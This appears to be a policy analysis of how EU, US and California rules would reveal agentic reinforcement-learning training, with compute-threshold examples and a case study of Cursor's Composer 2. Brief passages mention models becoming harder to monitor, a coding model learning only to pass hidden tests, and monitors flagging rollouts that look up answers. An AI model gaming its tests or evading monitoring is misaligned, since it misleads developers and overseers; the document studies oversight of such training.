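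Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, according to officials quoted by Euronext. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for the providers to get their models under control, and that the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In November the Commission followed up its earlier requests to both companies with further questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an account in the news outlet Rapporteur. According to a Commission spokesperson, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, a change in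 the risk landscape that signatories should already describe.

None of these questions, as the spokesperson described them, is about what the models had practised. The question about changed practices comes closest, because a company that had changed its environments or scoring after an incident could hardly answer it fully without saying so. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was assessing the replies and that, according to Bloomberg, formal investigations could open that month.

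Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, which objects that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify such claims, such as those about compute use and evaluation results. Verified compute figures, if split by stage of training, would show how much of a model's training was practice in environments. Verified evaluation results would only confirm that the agent is as capable as its developer says.

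### The four questions

The AI Office should be able to learn from any Model Report whether the developer used reinforcement learning, because even a high-level description of a modern training method would have to mention it.

The report is less certain to reveal whether the training tasks took many steps with tools. The Office will know from the test results and sample attempts that the model can work that way. A developer whose new version differs mainly in agentic training ought to say so when it compares the two versions, but "more reinforcement learning on coding" would be accepted.

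The report has no dedicated section for what the training rewarded. This information is most likely to appear in a careful analysis of how loss of control could happen or, after something has gone wrong, in a root cause analysis.

The developer doesn't have to say how much agentic training it did. The notification gives one total for compute, and the report need not break it down. The AI Office can request a breakdown under Article 91, and it now has better grounds to do so because it will already have read five of the agent's attempts.

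## Companies that add agentic training to another developer's model

A developer cannot document training that others add to its model without its knowledge. Song and colleagues trained another organisation's open model to repair software after its release, and any company can do the same with a model whose weights are public. The AI Act obliges that company to describe the extra training only if it counts as the provider of the resulting model. The Act does not specify when that happens, and *Recital 97* notes only that developers may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models". The working rule comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025.

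### The one-third test

In principle, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. To make this easier to check, the European Commission uses an "indicative criterion" of whether the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. The test applies to companies independent of the original developer. If the original developer does or commissions the extra training, the Commission regards the result as the same model, and the developer stays responsible for it. When a company fine-tunes a model through the developer's interface without holding the weights, who has modified the model depends on the facts, and an important one is who controls the weights.

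If a company downloads a base model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP and adds agentic RL on software repairs, the threshold is 10^24 FLOP.

| Agentic RL run | Share of the base model's compute | Is the company a provider? | If it cannot find out or estimate the base model's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 7% | No | Yes |
| 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 50% | Yes, if all of the compute counts | Yes |

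The last column uses the fallback thresholds. A company that can neither learn nor estimate the original compute uses a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) as its threshold if the base model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it does not. These are roughly the lowest thresholds possible for each class of model, so a company that doesn't know the compute faces a stricter test. For this base model, the fallback is 30 times lower than the actual threshold, and the smaller run easily exceeds it.

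The company therefore has a good reason to make an estimate. The Commission allows several methods, including a simple formula for some large language models,

$$C \approx 6PD$$

where $C$ is the training compute, $P$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Developers of open models often publish both numbers.

The Commission doesn't explain whether compute from successive training runs is added together. Six runs of 2 × 10^23 FLOP over a year would total 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over the threshold, though each run alone is far below it.

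### Does generating rollouts count?

The Commission never mentions rollouts in its guidelines, and it defines training compute in two ways that point to different answers.

For a model without systemic risk, training compute means only the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". In RL, this clearly includes the compute used to update the parameters on finished rollouts. It probably excludes the compute used to generate the rollouts, although a cautious company might count that too.

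For models with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model has it, the European Commission expects providers to count the cumulative training compute, which includes everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. If they train on synthetic data that isn't public, they must count the compute used to generate it, including for samples they discarded. Rollouts fit that description well, so the compute used to generate them very probably counts. Providers may leave out compute spent on evaluations, failed experiments and training reward models.

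The base model in the example is well below 10^25 FLOP, so the narrower definition applies, which puts the larger run close to the threshold. Generating a token takes roughly a third as many operations as training on it, because training needs a backward pass through the model as well as a forward one. If the company trains once on everything the model generates, generation takes about a quarter of the 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, leaving about 1.1 × 10^24 that counts, just over the threshold. But the company can discard rollouts that teach the model nothing. If the model generates one and a half times as many tokens as the company trains on, only 10^24 FLOP counts, and the company no longer exceeds the threshold.

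An estimate may also be off by up to 30%, as long as it reflects the company's best judgement. So two companies with identical training runs could honestly reach opposite conclusions about whether they are providers.

### What a new provider has to document

A company that passes the test takes on the duties of any other provider, but only for its own modification. Its technical documentation covers the changes it made, and its public summary covers the data it used to make them. The European Commission says in the notice accompanying the summary template that the company must also name the model it modified. The company does this in the template's "Model dependencies" field, where it also links to the base model's summary if there is one.

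These companies could publish the most revealing summaries under the Act. Their summaries would leave out the text used to pre-train the original model, just as they would for a new version of a developer's own model. If a company did only agentic RL, even a vague summary would describe agentic training.

The 3% rule on naming public datasets also becomes stricter in effect. A public collection of software repairs is too small to require naming when the summary also covers trillions of tokens of pre-training text, but it may be the largest item in a summary that covers only the modification.

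The confidential documentation becomes more informative in the same way. Its total for training compute covers only the modification, so an official who requested the documentation would learn how much agentic training the company did. But the company could describe what the training rewarded as vaguely as any other provider could.

These advantages weaken if the company takes the view that rollouts aren't training content, or if it mixes RL with other training.

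If the base model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes the modified model does too. The new provider must notify the Commission and assess the risks itself, because the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen such a large change.

However, a modified model can be presumed to pose systemic risk even when the company that modified it isn't a provider. If a company adds an agentic run of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to a base model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the run uses less than a third of the original compute, so the company isn't a provider. But the cumulative total, which includes the compute behind the inherited weights, is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission does not explain who would be responsible for that model.

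### Cursor's Composer 2

The clearest public case is Composer 2, released in March 2026 by Cursor, which sells a coding assistant. Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pre-training, mostly on code, followed by large-scale RL. During RL, the model worked on coding tasks in close copies of Cursor's product, with tools to read and edit files, run shell commands, and search the codebase and the web. The reward depended on whether the code was correct, concise and well engineered. Cursor also penalized bad habits, such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished, and taking too long over easy tasks.

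Lee Robinson of Cursor wrote in a post, reproduced by Dataconomy, that about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. By that count, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot, or about nine times the one-third threshold. Robinson did not explain how he had counted, and the figure may include compute used to generate rollouts. But Cursor would still reach the threshold if only a ninth of its compute counted.

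Cursor is very probably the provider of Composer 2 if it offers the model to customers in the EU. Cursor might argue that a specialized coding model is not a general-purpose model, since the Commission excludes models that can perform only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcription or chess. That argument looks weak for Composer 2, which started as a general model and also answers questions, writes plans and monitors long-running jobs.

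Composer 2 may even count as a model with systemic risk. Cursor's figures put its total training compute at about four times that of its base model, Kimi K2.5, so Composer 2 would pass 10^25 FLOP if Kimi K2.5 took more than 2.5 × 10^24. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion of its roughly one trillion parameters at a time. Under the Commission's formula, Moonshot would have reached 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP by training it on about 13 trillion tokens, around half of what NVIDIA used for the much smaller Nemotron 3 Nano. This rough calculation suggests that an application company can enter the strictest class by adding RL to a model that was outside it.

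Under the Act, Cursor would have had to name Kimi K2.5 in a public summary by the day it released Composer 2. Instead, Cursor did not mention Kimi at launch and confirmed the connection only after users had spotted references to the model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor's summary could not have linked to Moonshot's own, because the AI Accountability Lab's tracker still has none from that company.

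Cursor's technical report, however, is far more useful on agentic training than its summary would need to be, because it covers the tools, tasks and reward. A summary could satisfy the template with a paragraph on code datasets and a sentence on everything else, since the extra pre-training would supply most of the data. Neither Robinson's post nor the technical report separates RL compute from pre-training compute, although Moonshot's congratulatory post, quoted by Willison (2026), calls the RL "high-compute".

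Cursor released its next version, Composer 2.5, in May on the same base. *Model Drop*, a newsletter, reports that Cursor's own training made up 85% of the model's total compute (handyai, 2026), which would be nearly six times the base model's compute. Cursor disclosed the base model this time, but the deeplearning.ai article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* still lists the additional pre-training and fine-tuning data as undisclosed.

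### Below the threshold

Now suppose the company does only the smaller run, of 2 × 10^23 FLOP. It does not have to publish a summary, keep documentation for the AI Office or write a Model Report. The base developer's summary remains accurate but covers only that developer's own training. The AI Office can't easily ask about the run either, because its Article 91 power to request information applies to model providers. The company could sell the agent throughout the EU without telling anyone how it had trained it.

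The Commission might still claim that such a company is a provider, since the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the change is significant. But the company would have a good counterargument, because the Commission allows for exceptions on both sides of the compute figure when it defines a general-purpose model and makes no similar allowance for modifications. The Commission also says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute.

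Some companies publish a summary anyway. Microsoft has published one for MAI-DS-R1, a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it retrained mainly to answer questions the original avoided and to reduce harmful replies. Such retraining normally takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train a large model, so Microsoft probably did not have to publish one. Its summary shows that the form works for modified models, but the training it covers was not agentic.

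The Act's rules for AI systems, the finished products built on models, fill only part of the gap. As CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains, one company can have duties for a system while another has duties for the model inside it. The duties for systems do not depend on compute. For a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, Annex IV requires the provider to document how it developed the system, including how it modified other companies' pre-trained components and what the system is designed to optimise for. An agentic training run of any size would belong in this documentation, which the company keeps for regulators and the public doesn't see.

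High-risk systems have a separate test for modifications, based on the effects of the change. As Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, a change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in its original assessment and it affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose.

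But a coding agent is not normally high-risk, and most other systems only have duties unrelated to training, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, warns that the intended purpose and risk class of agents can be hard to determine. An agent sold for general office work might be used to sort job applications, even though its developer never treated it as a recruitment tool. The duty to keep this documentation has also not yet begun to apply, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems.

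### Is compute the right test?

The main argument for a compute test is that companies can apply it themselves. Compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, which developers can usually estimate. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* similarly called the 10^23 FLOP criterion for general-purpose models fairly straightforward. A test based on behaviour would require every company that fine-tunes a model to evaluate it before and after, and to argue about which differences matter.

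The high threshold also spares small firms. A business that adapts an open model to its own paperwork won't come near a third of the original compute, and the European Commission wants the "vast majority" of developers to be able to build on existing models without excessive burdens. The Commission conceded in 2025 that few modifications would meet the test at first, and called it "primarily forward-looking". Composer 2 bears out that prediction, and its results support the idea that large modifications change a model significantly. Cursor reports that scores rose from 36.0% for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3% for Composer 2 on its own benchmark of software tasks, and from 47.3% to 61.7% on Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work.

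The test can miss smaller amounts of training that also change a model's behaviour. The number of parameters in the Commission's formula is the same before and after the modification, so the test mostly compares the tokens used in the modification with those used in the original training. For a base model trained on 25 trillion tokens, like Nemotron 3 Nano, the threshold is about 8.3 trillion. At a guess of 50,000 tokens per attempt, a company would have to train on about 170 million attempts at software repairs before it became a provider. Shen and colleagues produced a capable coding agent with about 200,000 transcripts, which at the same length would come to 10 billion tokens, or 0.04% of the tokens used to train such a base model.

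That example is about imitation because developers rarely publish the compute they used for RL. In *MCP-Universe RL*, RL alone made the average response about five times longer. Such changes matter to people who worry about agents because a model that works longer before stopping gives its user less chance to intervene.

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider compute, cost, and the amount and variety of data as possible proxies for a change in behaviour. They conclude that none of them is ready to use without experiments to validate it, because fine-tuning methods differ too much in efficiency. For example, one popular method trains only a small set of added parameters and so uses much less compute than updating the whole model. CERRE (2025) similarly argues that the Act's compute thresholds may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as fine-tuning, distillation and small specialised models improve.

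The Commission's justification for a relative threshold also accounts for only part of the original compute. The Commission reasons, fairly, that a model with more parameters should have a higher threshold because training it on a given amount of data takes more compute. But the original compute also grows with the number of pre-training tokens, which doesn't affect how much compute a later modification takes. If two base models are the same size but one was trained on three times as much text, a company can give that one three times as much agentic training before it has to disclose anything, even though that model will often make the more capable agent.

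Measuring behaviour directly would not necessarily solve this. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to test the original and modified models on a broad range of tasks and add up the differences in capability. They say a model that had improved only at a few specific tasks would not count as new, and a company could claim this of a model it had trained to repair software. They also acknowledge that a model's propensities, and therefore its risks, may change while its capabilities stay the same, but they leave a method for detecting such changes to future work.

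A simpler alternative would be to keep the compute test for the full set of duties and require a short public notice, which a small firm could write in a few sentences, for any smaller modification that used RL with tools. California's AB 2013 already avoids a compute test by covering modifications that materially change what the system does or how well it does it.

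## The rescinded United States reporting rules for large training runs

Most of the EU's duties begin when a model reaches the market. From October 2023 to January 2025, United States policy was to require reports earlier, while a developer was still planning its training. President Biden created this requirement in Executive Order 14110, and the Commerce Department later proposed making the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office, and the federal government now relies on voluntary commitments. The old rules are still a useful comparison because they covered plans for future training and models that a company never sells, which the EU rules mostly miss.

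### Executive Order 14110

The Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, carries the text of the order. In section 4.2, Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to. These are models with at least tens of billions of parameters that can do a wide range of tasks, including some that seriously threaten security. The order's examples of such threats include helping a novice to make weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. Companies had to report on three subjects:

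- "any ongoing or planned activities related to training, developing, or producing" such models, including how they protected the training from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for a model's flaws and dangers, and what the company had done about them

Congress had passed no law requiring these reports, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act lets a president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" in order to administer it, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, pointed out the mismatch between this Cold War law and the order's broader concerns, such as discrimination and job losses. Because of this legal basis, Commerce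 had to justify each kind of information by its use to national defence.

The duty applied above certain computing thresholds, which Commerce could update. It proposed to change some of them in 2024.

| Subject | Executive order (2023) | Proposed rule (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | A training run of more than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
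| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second, in one data centre | More than 10^20 operations per second, with links faster than 300 gigabits per second, at any number of sites |

The order's general threshold for models, 10^26 operations, was ten times the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A cluster at the order's threshold for clusters would need about 11.6 days at its theoretical top speed to perform that many operations, and real clusters are slower. The cluster reports would have shown how much computing power a company had and where, but not what it was for.

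Biden also directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with hacking. At a minimum, those reports had to identify the customer and disclose that the training run existed, but they did not have to describe the training.

### What the government collected

On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. It described the survey briefly that September, when it proposed the quarterly rule in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and said the survey had gathered the information that section 4.2 called for.

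Commerce did not describe the companies' answers, and the Defense Production Act forbids the government to publish such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence. Outsiders therefore don't know whether any company mentioned reinforcement learning. The answers may have mostly covered plans and clusters. Commerce estimated in September that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and that its threshold for models was higher than the compute used to train "all or virtually all models in use".

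### The proposed quarterly rule

Under the proposed rule, a company would have had to email Commerce every quarter if it had carried out an "applicable activity" or planned one in the next six months. The only applicable activities were conducting a training run above 10^26 operations and acquiring or building a large cluster.

Commerce would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete reply and seven to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm that each quarter for seven quarters. The law firm Hinckley Allen warned in *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI* that companies that failed to comply would risk civil and criminal penalties.

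The questions had to cover the subjects in the order and anything else relevant to the models' safety and reliability, and Commerce could ask about other subjects too. Commerce defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power" and gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as one example. That example is a form of preference training, but it would still have been hard for a company to argue that RL in a sandbox fell outside the rule.

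Commerce accepted comments until 11 October 2024. It particularly wanted views on how often companies should report, how the government should store the sensitive information they submit, and where to set the thresholds.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Commerce had written its proposal to carry out section 4.2 of the revoked order, so the revocation removed the main reason for the proposal. An executive order can't repeal the Defense Production Act, so a later president could use it for a similar survey if Congress keeps the Act's powers in force.

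### What a quarterly report would have shown

Suppose the proposed rule had taken effect, and the developer of the spreadsheet-repairing model planned to pre-train it from May to August using 2 × 10^26 operations. The developer also planned a month of agentic RL in November, using another 4 × 10^25 operations.

| Email due | Looks ahead to | Pre-training | Agentic RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April | 15 October | Planned | Too far ahead to report |
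| 15 July | 15 January | Under way | Planned, if it counts |
| 15 October | 15 April | Finished in August | Planned, if it counts |
| 15 January | 15 July | Nothing new | Finished, if it counts |

It is unclear whether the RL counts. As a separate training run, its 4 × 10^25 operations are well below the threshold. If all of the model's training is one run, the total is 2.4 × 10^26 and the RL is part of a reportable activity. Commerce's definition fits either reading, because "any process" could mean one stage or the whole sequence. The order's threshold applied to the total operations used to train a model, which favours counting the RL, but Commerce did not explain why it had switched from models to runs.

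A company's email had to identify the activity, and "one training run above 10^26 operations, May to August" would probably have been enough. Officials would have learned that a large run was coming and roughly how large it was, but not what tasks the model would train on.

The follow-up questions could have revealed much more. Commerce's first topic covered any ongoing or planned training-related activity, with no minimum size, so officials could have asked in April what would follow pre-training. But the developer might honestly have replied only "reinforcement learning on coding and other tasks", because it would not yet have chosen the environments.

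The October email would have been better timed. Even if the RL didn't count, the developer would have been reporting the pre-training that ended in August, so it would have had to answer new questions in the following weeks. By then it would have known which tools the model was using and what the hidden tests checked. But in January, if the RL didn't count, the developer could have sent a one-line confirmation that it had no applicable activities, and the questions would have stopped just as the run finished.

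Commerce may have intended to prevent this. It wrote in its explanation of the rule that the company must confirm it has "no additions, updates, or changes" to its last report, which a developer that had just completed a month of agentic training could hardly do. But the text of the proposed regulation only requires the company to confirm that it had no applicable activities.

The rule could have missed further training on an existing model, even when that training was the change that mattered most for agency. If the developer had pre-trained the model two years earlier and now added the same month of software practice, no recent pre-training run would have prompted questions. The developer would have had nothing to report unless Commerce counted the old and new training together.

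Companies that build on other developers' models would almost never have had to report. Even if the base model for Cursor's Composer 2 took 10^25 operations to train, the total would be about 4 × 10^25, which is below the US threshold on either reading. Shen and colleagues' imitation training would have needed far less computation.

### Would Commerce have asked the right questions?

The Commerce Department wanted to know how companies were "training those models to respond to different kinds of inputs" because the military needs products that behave reliably. A coding model that had learned only to pass hidden tests would be unreliable for writing aircraft software. An official could therefore have asked about the scoring rule used to reward the model without going beyond the Defense Production Act.

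Companies would also have had plenty of time to write a page on their training environments. Commerce estimated that the new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Split equally among fifteen companies, that is about 333 hours each per year, or 83 per quarter. But Commerce never published a list of its questions, and its stated priorities were security, stolen weights and dangerous capabilities, so whether the reports covered agentic training would have depended on an official thinking to ask about it.

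The rule's best feature was that it applied to training, whether or not the company sold the model. A developer that kept its strongest agent for its own engineers would still have had to report the training run, whereas the EU Act leaves room to dispute whether such a run must be reported. Reports would also have been due every quarter, unlike the compute notice that providers send the European Commission.

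Looking six months ahead would mainly have helped officials know when to ask about agentic training. Commerce could not have stopped a run, since the order and the proposed rule only required companies to report and answer questions. The public would have learned nothing, for the same reason it knows nothing about the 2024 survey.

### Federal arrangements in December 2026

Under Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, developers can still voluntarily disclose "covered frontier models" to the federal government before public release, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order explicitly prohibits licensing or preclearance requirements and gives the government less time with each model than the 90 days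 in an earlier outline.

The framework for these reviews is for testing models' hacking capabilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not tell Semafor whether it would publish it (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). On 9 September, AI policy advocates urged Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

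The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation runs similar tests. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it early versions of their models so it can assess the models' capabilities and security, according to Giga Law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The center's publications include evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a joint assessment with Britain's AI Security Institute of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities, according to Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. Like the AI Office's evaluations, these tests measure what a model does, not how its developer trained it.

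The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, comes closer to training itself. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

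1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and guard against unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in December. By 31 December 2026 each company should form its safety team, hire an auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have the board committee hold a first compliance review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

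None of this requires a company to disclose its training methods, but a serious audit of the first layer would probably uncover agentic training. If a company's controls included a program that flagged rollouts in which the coding model looked up the official repair, an auditor checking whether the program worked would need to read rollouts, see which tools the model had, and understand the scoring rule. The auditor could learn more than Commerce would have learned from most quarterly reports.

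The auditor would then report to the board. As Mascellino describes the Accord, companies don't have to publish the findings or send them to the government. A company could also have its auditor examine only the controls on released models, although that would be hard to reconcile with the words "during training". The roadmap is the document most likely to be public. It covers safety controls, though a developer could mention its RL environments there.

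Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the Accord also has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. The signatories accept that its measures may eventually become law. Congress has not enacted them, which leaves binding rules on AI developers largely to states such as California and New York.

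### The four questions

The quarterly reports would not have revealed whether a developer used reinforcement learning (RL) unless Commerce had asked. That would have been an obvious question, since Commerce had named a form of RL in its definition of training.

Neither the order nor the proposed rule required companies to say whether the training tasks involved many steps and tool use. Red-team results on exploiting software or self-replication would have shown that a finished model could do such tasks.

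No rule required companies to describe the reward, and Commerce's interest in reliability was the best available reason to ask about it.

The proposed rule could have been unusually informative about the amount of agentic training. If a developer spent more than 10^26 operations on RL alone, it would have had to report that run even under the narrow reading, and might have listed it separately from pre-training. The EU's forms don't require a model's original developer to separate the two. Neither do the present voluntary commitments, so an auditor might learn the figure, but the government and the public would have no right to it.

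## California's training-data law, AB 2013

The federal reporting rules would have covered only the few companies with the largest training runs, and officials would have kept the answers confidential. California's AB 2013 has no compute threshold, and it requires developers to publish their disclosures on their own websites. But the law is about data, and a developer can describe its data without mentioning reinforcement learning, tools or rewards. OpenAI mentions none of them in its summary.

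### Who must publish, and when

Since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) has required the developer of a generative AI system to post documentation about its training data before offering the system to Californians, whether or not they pay for it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2024. It defines a developer as any person, company or state or local agency that "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" an AI system for members of the public to use. Generative AI means systems that can produce text, images, video or audio resembling their training data.

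The law covers systems released as far back as the start of 2022. The law firm Perkins Coie warned that developers might have to compile records for older models after the fact. That would be harder for reinforcement learning than for a fixed collection of text, because a developer that has deleted its rollouts may have little left to count.

AB 2013 exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity, systems that only operate aircraft in the national airspace, and systems built for national security or defence and available only to a federal entity. An agent that only detects intruders in computer networks might qualify for the security exemption, however much agentic training it had, but a general coding agent would not. The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, notes that the law does not exempt small companies or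 models with public weights. The law does not cover models that a company keeps for its own staff, since the public can't use them.

### Companies that modify a model

A developer must also post documentation before releasing a "substantial modification", meaning an update to a system that "materially changes its functionality or performance", including through fine-tuning. A company whose agentic training run falls below the EU's one-third test has nothing to publish in Europe, but it would have to post a summary in California if the run materially changed the system.

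The legislature did not define "materially". The imitation training that made Song and colleagues' model a capable coding agent would qualify on any reading, but a developer could argue that the small gain from later reinforcement learning was routine improvement. *MCP-Universe RL* is a harder case because the model's responses grew far more than its success rate did. Someone worried about agents would call that growth a change in functionality, but a company's lawyer might disagree.

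Sources disagree about whether AB 2013 covers companies that modify another developer's model. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes late amendments in the state Senate as confining the duty to a system's original developer. But the final text defines a developer to include anyone who "substantially modifies" a system, and the law firm Goodwin reads it as potentially covering companies that rework other developers' models. A developer has to document only "the data used by the developer", so each company would most likely be responsible only for its own training. Cursor would describe the data it used to train Composer 2, and Moonshot would describe the data it used to train the base model. None of the law's twelve items would require Cursor to name that base model.

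### The twelve items

The documentation must include a high-level summary of the datasets used to develop the system. The table applies the summary's twelve items to the developer of the spreadsheet-repairing model.

| Item | Could it touch agentic training? |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Yes, if the developer names a vendor of tasks or a model that supplied transcripts |
| 2. How the datasets further the system's intended purpose | Yes, for example "to teach the model to repair software using tools" |
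| 3. Number of data points, in ranges, with estimates for dynamic datasets | Yes, if the developer counts tasks or rollouts separately |
| 4. Types of data points, which for labelled data means the types of labels | Possibly, if a pass or fail from the hidden tests is a label |
| 5. Copyright, trademark or patent protection | No |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Hardly, since a yes could refer to books or to bug reports |
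| 7. Personal information | No |
| 8. Aggregate consumer information | No |
| 9. Cleaning, processing or modification, and its purpose | Yes, if the developer turned ordinary programs into repair tasks |
| 10. When the developer collected the data | Hardly |
| 11. When the developer first used each dataset | A little, since a late date suggests post-training |
| 12. Whether the developer used synthetic data generation | Only as a yes or no |

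Item 4 is the only one that comes close to covering the reward. In a collection of scored rollouts, each attempt is marked 1 or 0, much as a photograph in an older dataset might be labelled "cat". If the collection counts as labelled data, the developer has to describe the type of label, and the accurate description would be "whether the hidden tests passed". The drafters don't seem to have had scored rollouts in mind, and a developer could argue that a reward is computed during training and was never part of a dataset.

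Item 9 goes further than the EU template in one respect. If a developer makes tasks by removing pieces of programs it has already listed, it might not have to disclose anything more under the template, but in California it must say that it modified the data and state the purpose.

### Could "dataset" cover tasks and rollouts?

The legislature did not define "dataset". Goodwin (2025) reads the word broadly, as any item used to train the system, partly because lawmakers assumed that copyright might protect some of the data. Bug reports and copies of faulty programs easily fit that reading. The summary also covers datasets used in a system's "development", which is broader than training. A developer that used a set of tasks only to choose between two versions of its model should therefore arguably include that set.

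It is harder to tell whether the law covers rollouts, because they don't exist until the model starts work. Two parts of the text support including them. Item 3 allows estimated figures "for dynamic datasets", so the drafters accepted that a dataset can keep growing. The basic duty is also to document "the data used by the developer to train" the system, and the summary of datasets is only one required part of that documentation. The model learns from its rollouts, so they are data used to train it even if they don't count as a dataset.

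However, most of the twelve items are written for data that has an owner, a licence and a collection date. A rollout, such as a model's attempt to fix an export function, has none of these in any useful sense. The better reading is still that rollouts count, and the case for this is slightly stronger than under the EU template. Under either law, a single phrase mentioning them would be enough disclosure.

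AB 2013 defines training to include "testing, validating, or fine tuning", which is broader than the EU Act's definition. This could cover a developer's hidden tests, since they check the code that the model writes and so, in a sense, test the model. But the definition also covers benchmarks the developer used only to measure the finished product, so an entry such as "software-repair tasks" would not show whether the model was trained on those tasks or only evaluated on them.

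"Synthetic data generation" fits agentic training worst, although it sounds most promising. The statute defines it as using seed data to create artificial data that share some of the seed data's statistical characteristics. The method in *CodeMidas* fits this definition, because the seed is a working program and the result is the same program with a part missing. A rollout doesn't fit, because its seed would be a bug report, and 30 tool calls with their results look nothing like a bug report. Treating the model's pre-training text as the seed would make everything a chatbot writes synthetic data. Environments that generate unlimited problems from code have no seed data.

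The definition matters less than it might because item 12 requires only a yes or no answer. A developer "may" explain what the synthetic data was for but doesn't have to.

### How much detail is enough

The law's vagueness arose as the bill moved through the legislature. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee presented the bill as a way to help Californians make informed decisions about the AI systems they buy and use. Trade associations objected that it was vague and threatened trade secrets. According to Shen, Liu and colleagues, committee amendments then reduced "a description" of the datasets to "a high-level summary", and the Senate version allowed general ranges instead of counts.

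No official has explained what "high-level" means. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) predicted that other developers would use the first disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic as a guide.

### What developers have published

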